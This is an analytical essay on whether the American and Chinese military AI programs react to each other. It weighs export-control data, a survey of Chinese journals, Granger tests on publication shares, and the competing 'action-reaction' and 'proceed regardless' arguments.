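The second row is a problem for the theory. The Chinese state still ran the economy between 1971 and 1978, so controls should have stayed tight, but they loosened because Washington wanted China's help against Moscow. Kot accepts that distinguishability became important only around 1990, once the United States wanted to trade with Chinese civilians without arming the PLA. That is reasonable, but it leaves him with one real change to explain, the tightening under Xi, which happened while relations between the two governments were also getting worse.

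The Entity List doesn't solve this. Kot wrote a program to collect the listings and used a language model to sort the official reasons. Chinese entries for supporting military uses rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, about two-thirds of all Chinese additions. These figures show that Washington came to see more Chinese companies as military suppliers, or at least gave that reason more often. But the sharp rise began with Huawei in 2019, more than six years after Xi took power. Officials listed Huawei mainly for allegedly violating sanctions on Iran, and Kot thinks they also wanted concessions in trade talks.

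Kot recognizes the main rival explanation, that hostility causes both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies can't be trusted. To separate the two, he proposes comparing two periods in which Washington felt equally threatened by China but could tell civilian users from military ones more easily in one than in the other. Looser controls in the easier period would support his theory, while equally strict controls in both would suggest that hostility explains them.

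He warns that there may be no such pair of periods. He also thinks that distinguishability is partly a matter of interpretation, and that worries about Chinese companies are part of what makes China seem threatening. This is probably true, but it makes his causal claim very hard to test, because nobody can hold the perceived threat constant while changing part of it.

Even if Kot is right, he has shown an American reaction only in trade policy. The thesis doesn't test whether Chinese military AI led the Pentagon to build anything, and it leaves out how Beijing sees the United States. Kot also usefully predicts that both governments' reactions will shift from export controls to support for their own companies, because each will have less to withhold from the other as the two technology industries separate.

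### The view from Chinese journals

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University paper, examines the side that Kot leaves out. The researchers collected every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022, which they analyzed through close reading and word counts. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they used its name more often than the names of all other countries combined.

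The paper concludes that American success in AI became a major source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and sped up China's plans. It also finds that these strategists wanted to catch up with the United States and said much less about overtaking it. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use.

The word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Chinese articles on tanks or field hospitals might mention the United States just as often, given that it has the world's largest military budget. A comparison with articles on other military subjects would show whether writers on AI were unusually concerned with America.

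The oldest article, from 1988, described American work on AI for military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency", but Chinese defense writers showed very little interest until 2015. If American progress were enough to provoke a Chinese response, they should have taken up the warning sooner. Perhaps they didn't because AI didn't work very well in 1988, in which case the state of the technology mattered at least as much as the rival's interest in it.

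Interest grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, after the Third Offset Strategy and during the excitement over AlphaGo. The paper treats both as shocks that compelled China to react, although only the Third Offset Strategy was an American military move. Yearly article counts can't separate the effects of the two, and the paper acknowledges that China had AI initiatives before 2016.

Cai et al.'s 2024 article on Sino-American intelligent weapons focuses more on where the rivalry is heading. They argue that AI changes the traditional arms race because information travels faster and governments must reassess what they gain and lose by competing. They warn that if the two countries don't adapt, they could fall into five traps that reinforce one another. They note that Washington calls China a strategic competitor and that Beijing sees American AI weapons as an attempt to contain it. Those positions are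 evidence that both sides are aware of the rivalry, but showing that the traps reinforce one another would require more, such as a case in which one side's weapon led the other to build something it hadn't planned.

### Numbers, but not on military AI

A brief search found no quantitative test from 2025 or 2026 of whether changes in the American or Chinese military AI program cause changes in the other. The closest study it found, Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), ran Granger tests on each country's share of the world's AI papers. Past American shares helped predict China's (p = 0.017), but the evidence for the reverse was weaker (p = 0.061).

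This is weak evidence that China follows the United States, because Hung ran 12 such tests, one for each ordered pair among China, the United States, the European Union and India. If none of the four influenced another and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 46 percent. A standard correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004, which none of the results reached.

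The countries' shares are also linked because they must add up to 100 percent. Suppose only two countries publish AI papers, and each writes 100 a year. If China then writes 300, the American share falls from 50 to 25 percent even though American output hasn't changed. Hung mentions both problems and treats the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Most of the papers also presumably had nothing to do with weapons.

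Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports on another comparison, by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra. They gave the United States and China a yes or no on each of five factors, including regulation, private-sector strength and dependence on foreign chips. They concluded that government investment and military integration were the most decisive factors for leading in AI.

The study can't show which factors are necessary for leadership, because both of its cases are leaders. Any factor the two countries share will look necessary, and any other will look unnecessary. Five yes-or-no factors allow 32 combinations, of which the study observed at most two. A country that spent heavily, tied AI closely to its military and still fell behind would be much more informative. The study also doesn't examine why the two governments spent the money, so its result would be the same whether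 or not they feared each other.

### The case for reaction

People who believe that the two sides drive each other argue that no government can be sure what a rival will do with a new technology, especially software, and that guessing wrong could mean losing a war. In their view, each side therefore prepares for the worst, which creates the security dilemma that Scharre describes.

Chinese writers have described this fear themselves. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University argued in 2016 that an army with old equipment could replace it, and that one behind in information technology could gradually catch up. He thought an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war could come before it caught up. Someone who believes this would consider it reckless to wait and see what the Americans build.

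The most persuasive part of the argument is its explanation of how two governments could end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Senior American officers have tried to signal restraint, according to an article in China-US Focus, but without trust or good channels of communication, both sides fear falling behind and spend more.

### The case that China would proceed regardless

The opposing case starts from China's own ambitions. Kot, who doesn't share this view, summarizes a 2018 paper by Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim on the "innovation imperative". Kennedy and Lim argue that a rising power needs new technology to keep its economy growing, and that the leading power then tries to cut off the supply. On this account, China acts first for its own reasons, and the United States does most of the reacting. Rush Doshi similarly sees Chinese policy as a long-term strategy to displace American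 influence in Asia. A government with that strategy would want military AI even if the Pentagon had not signed a contract with OpenAI.

China also has commercial reasons to develop AI. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford brief, reports that a new AI patent raises a Chinese company's stock price more than other patents do. Companies therefore have a reason to invent even without military demand, and military-civil fusion exists to pass their inventions to the PLA. The brief also finds that private Chinese firms cite patents from state-owned companies and universities more often than those from other private firms, which suggests that Chinese industry learns a lot from state research. Its full title adds that China "still learns more from America", but China can learn from American inventors without reacting to the US military.

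Supporters of this view can also cite Kempkey and colleagues, who report that militaries outside the rivalry moved money into autonomous systems, defenses against drones and AI for command after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. If those countries did so, China probably would have too, even without the rivalry.

A similar argument applies to the United States. Shkurti Özdemir recounts that in 1963 the Pentagon's research agency gave MIT $2.2 million for AI research, mainly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. That American military AI is much older than the present contest with China suggests that the United States would want some military AI whoever its rival was, though perhaps less of it and later.

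### Where the two readings part

Analysts who disagree about whether China is reacting to the United States are often answering different questions. Those who say China would proceed regardless usually mean that it would not stop if the United States held back on AI, while those who see a reaction often mean that American power as a whole pushes China to modernize. The PLA's requests for submarine-hunting software suggest that both could be right.

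They do disagree about some facts:

| Question | If China is mainly reacting to American AI | If China would proceed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| What would the PLA do if the Pentagon slowed its AI programs? | Slow down too, at least somewhat | Continue as planned |
| What will the PLA do once it thinks it has caught up? | Feel less pressure to hurry | Keep going until it meets its own goals |
| Did the Third Offset Strategy change what Chinese leaders decided? | Yes, it changed or sped up their plans | No, it gave officers a new argument for existing plans |
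| Do similar militaries without such a rival adopt AI as quickly? | No | Yes, if they can afford it |

According to the study that Inkstick covered, the best American language models led the best Chinese ones by about 9 percent on a popular ranking in early 2024, and by less than 2 percent a year later. If the Lancaster paper is right that Chinese strategists mostly want to catch up, their urgency should fade as they come to believe that the military gap has closed too. Proponents of the action-reaction view might reply that a narrow gap frightens both sides, since either could suddenly fall behind. This is plausible, but they should say in advance what Chinese behavior would prove them wrong.
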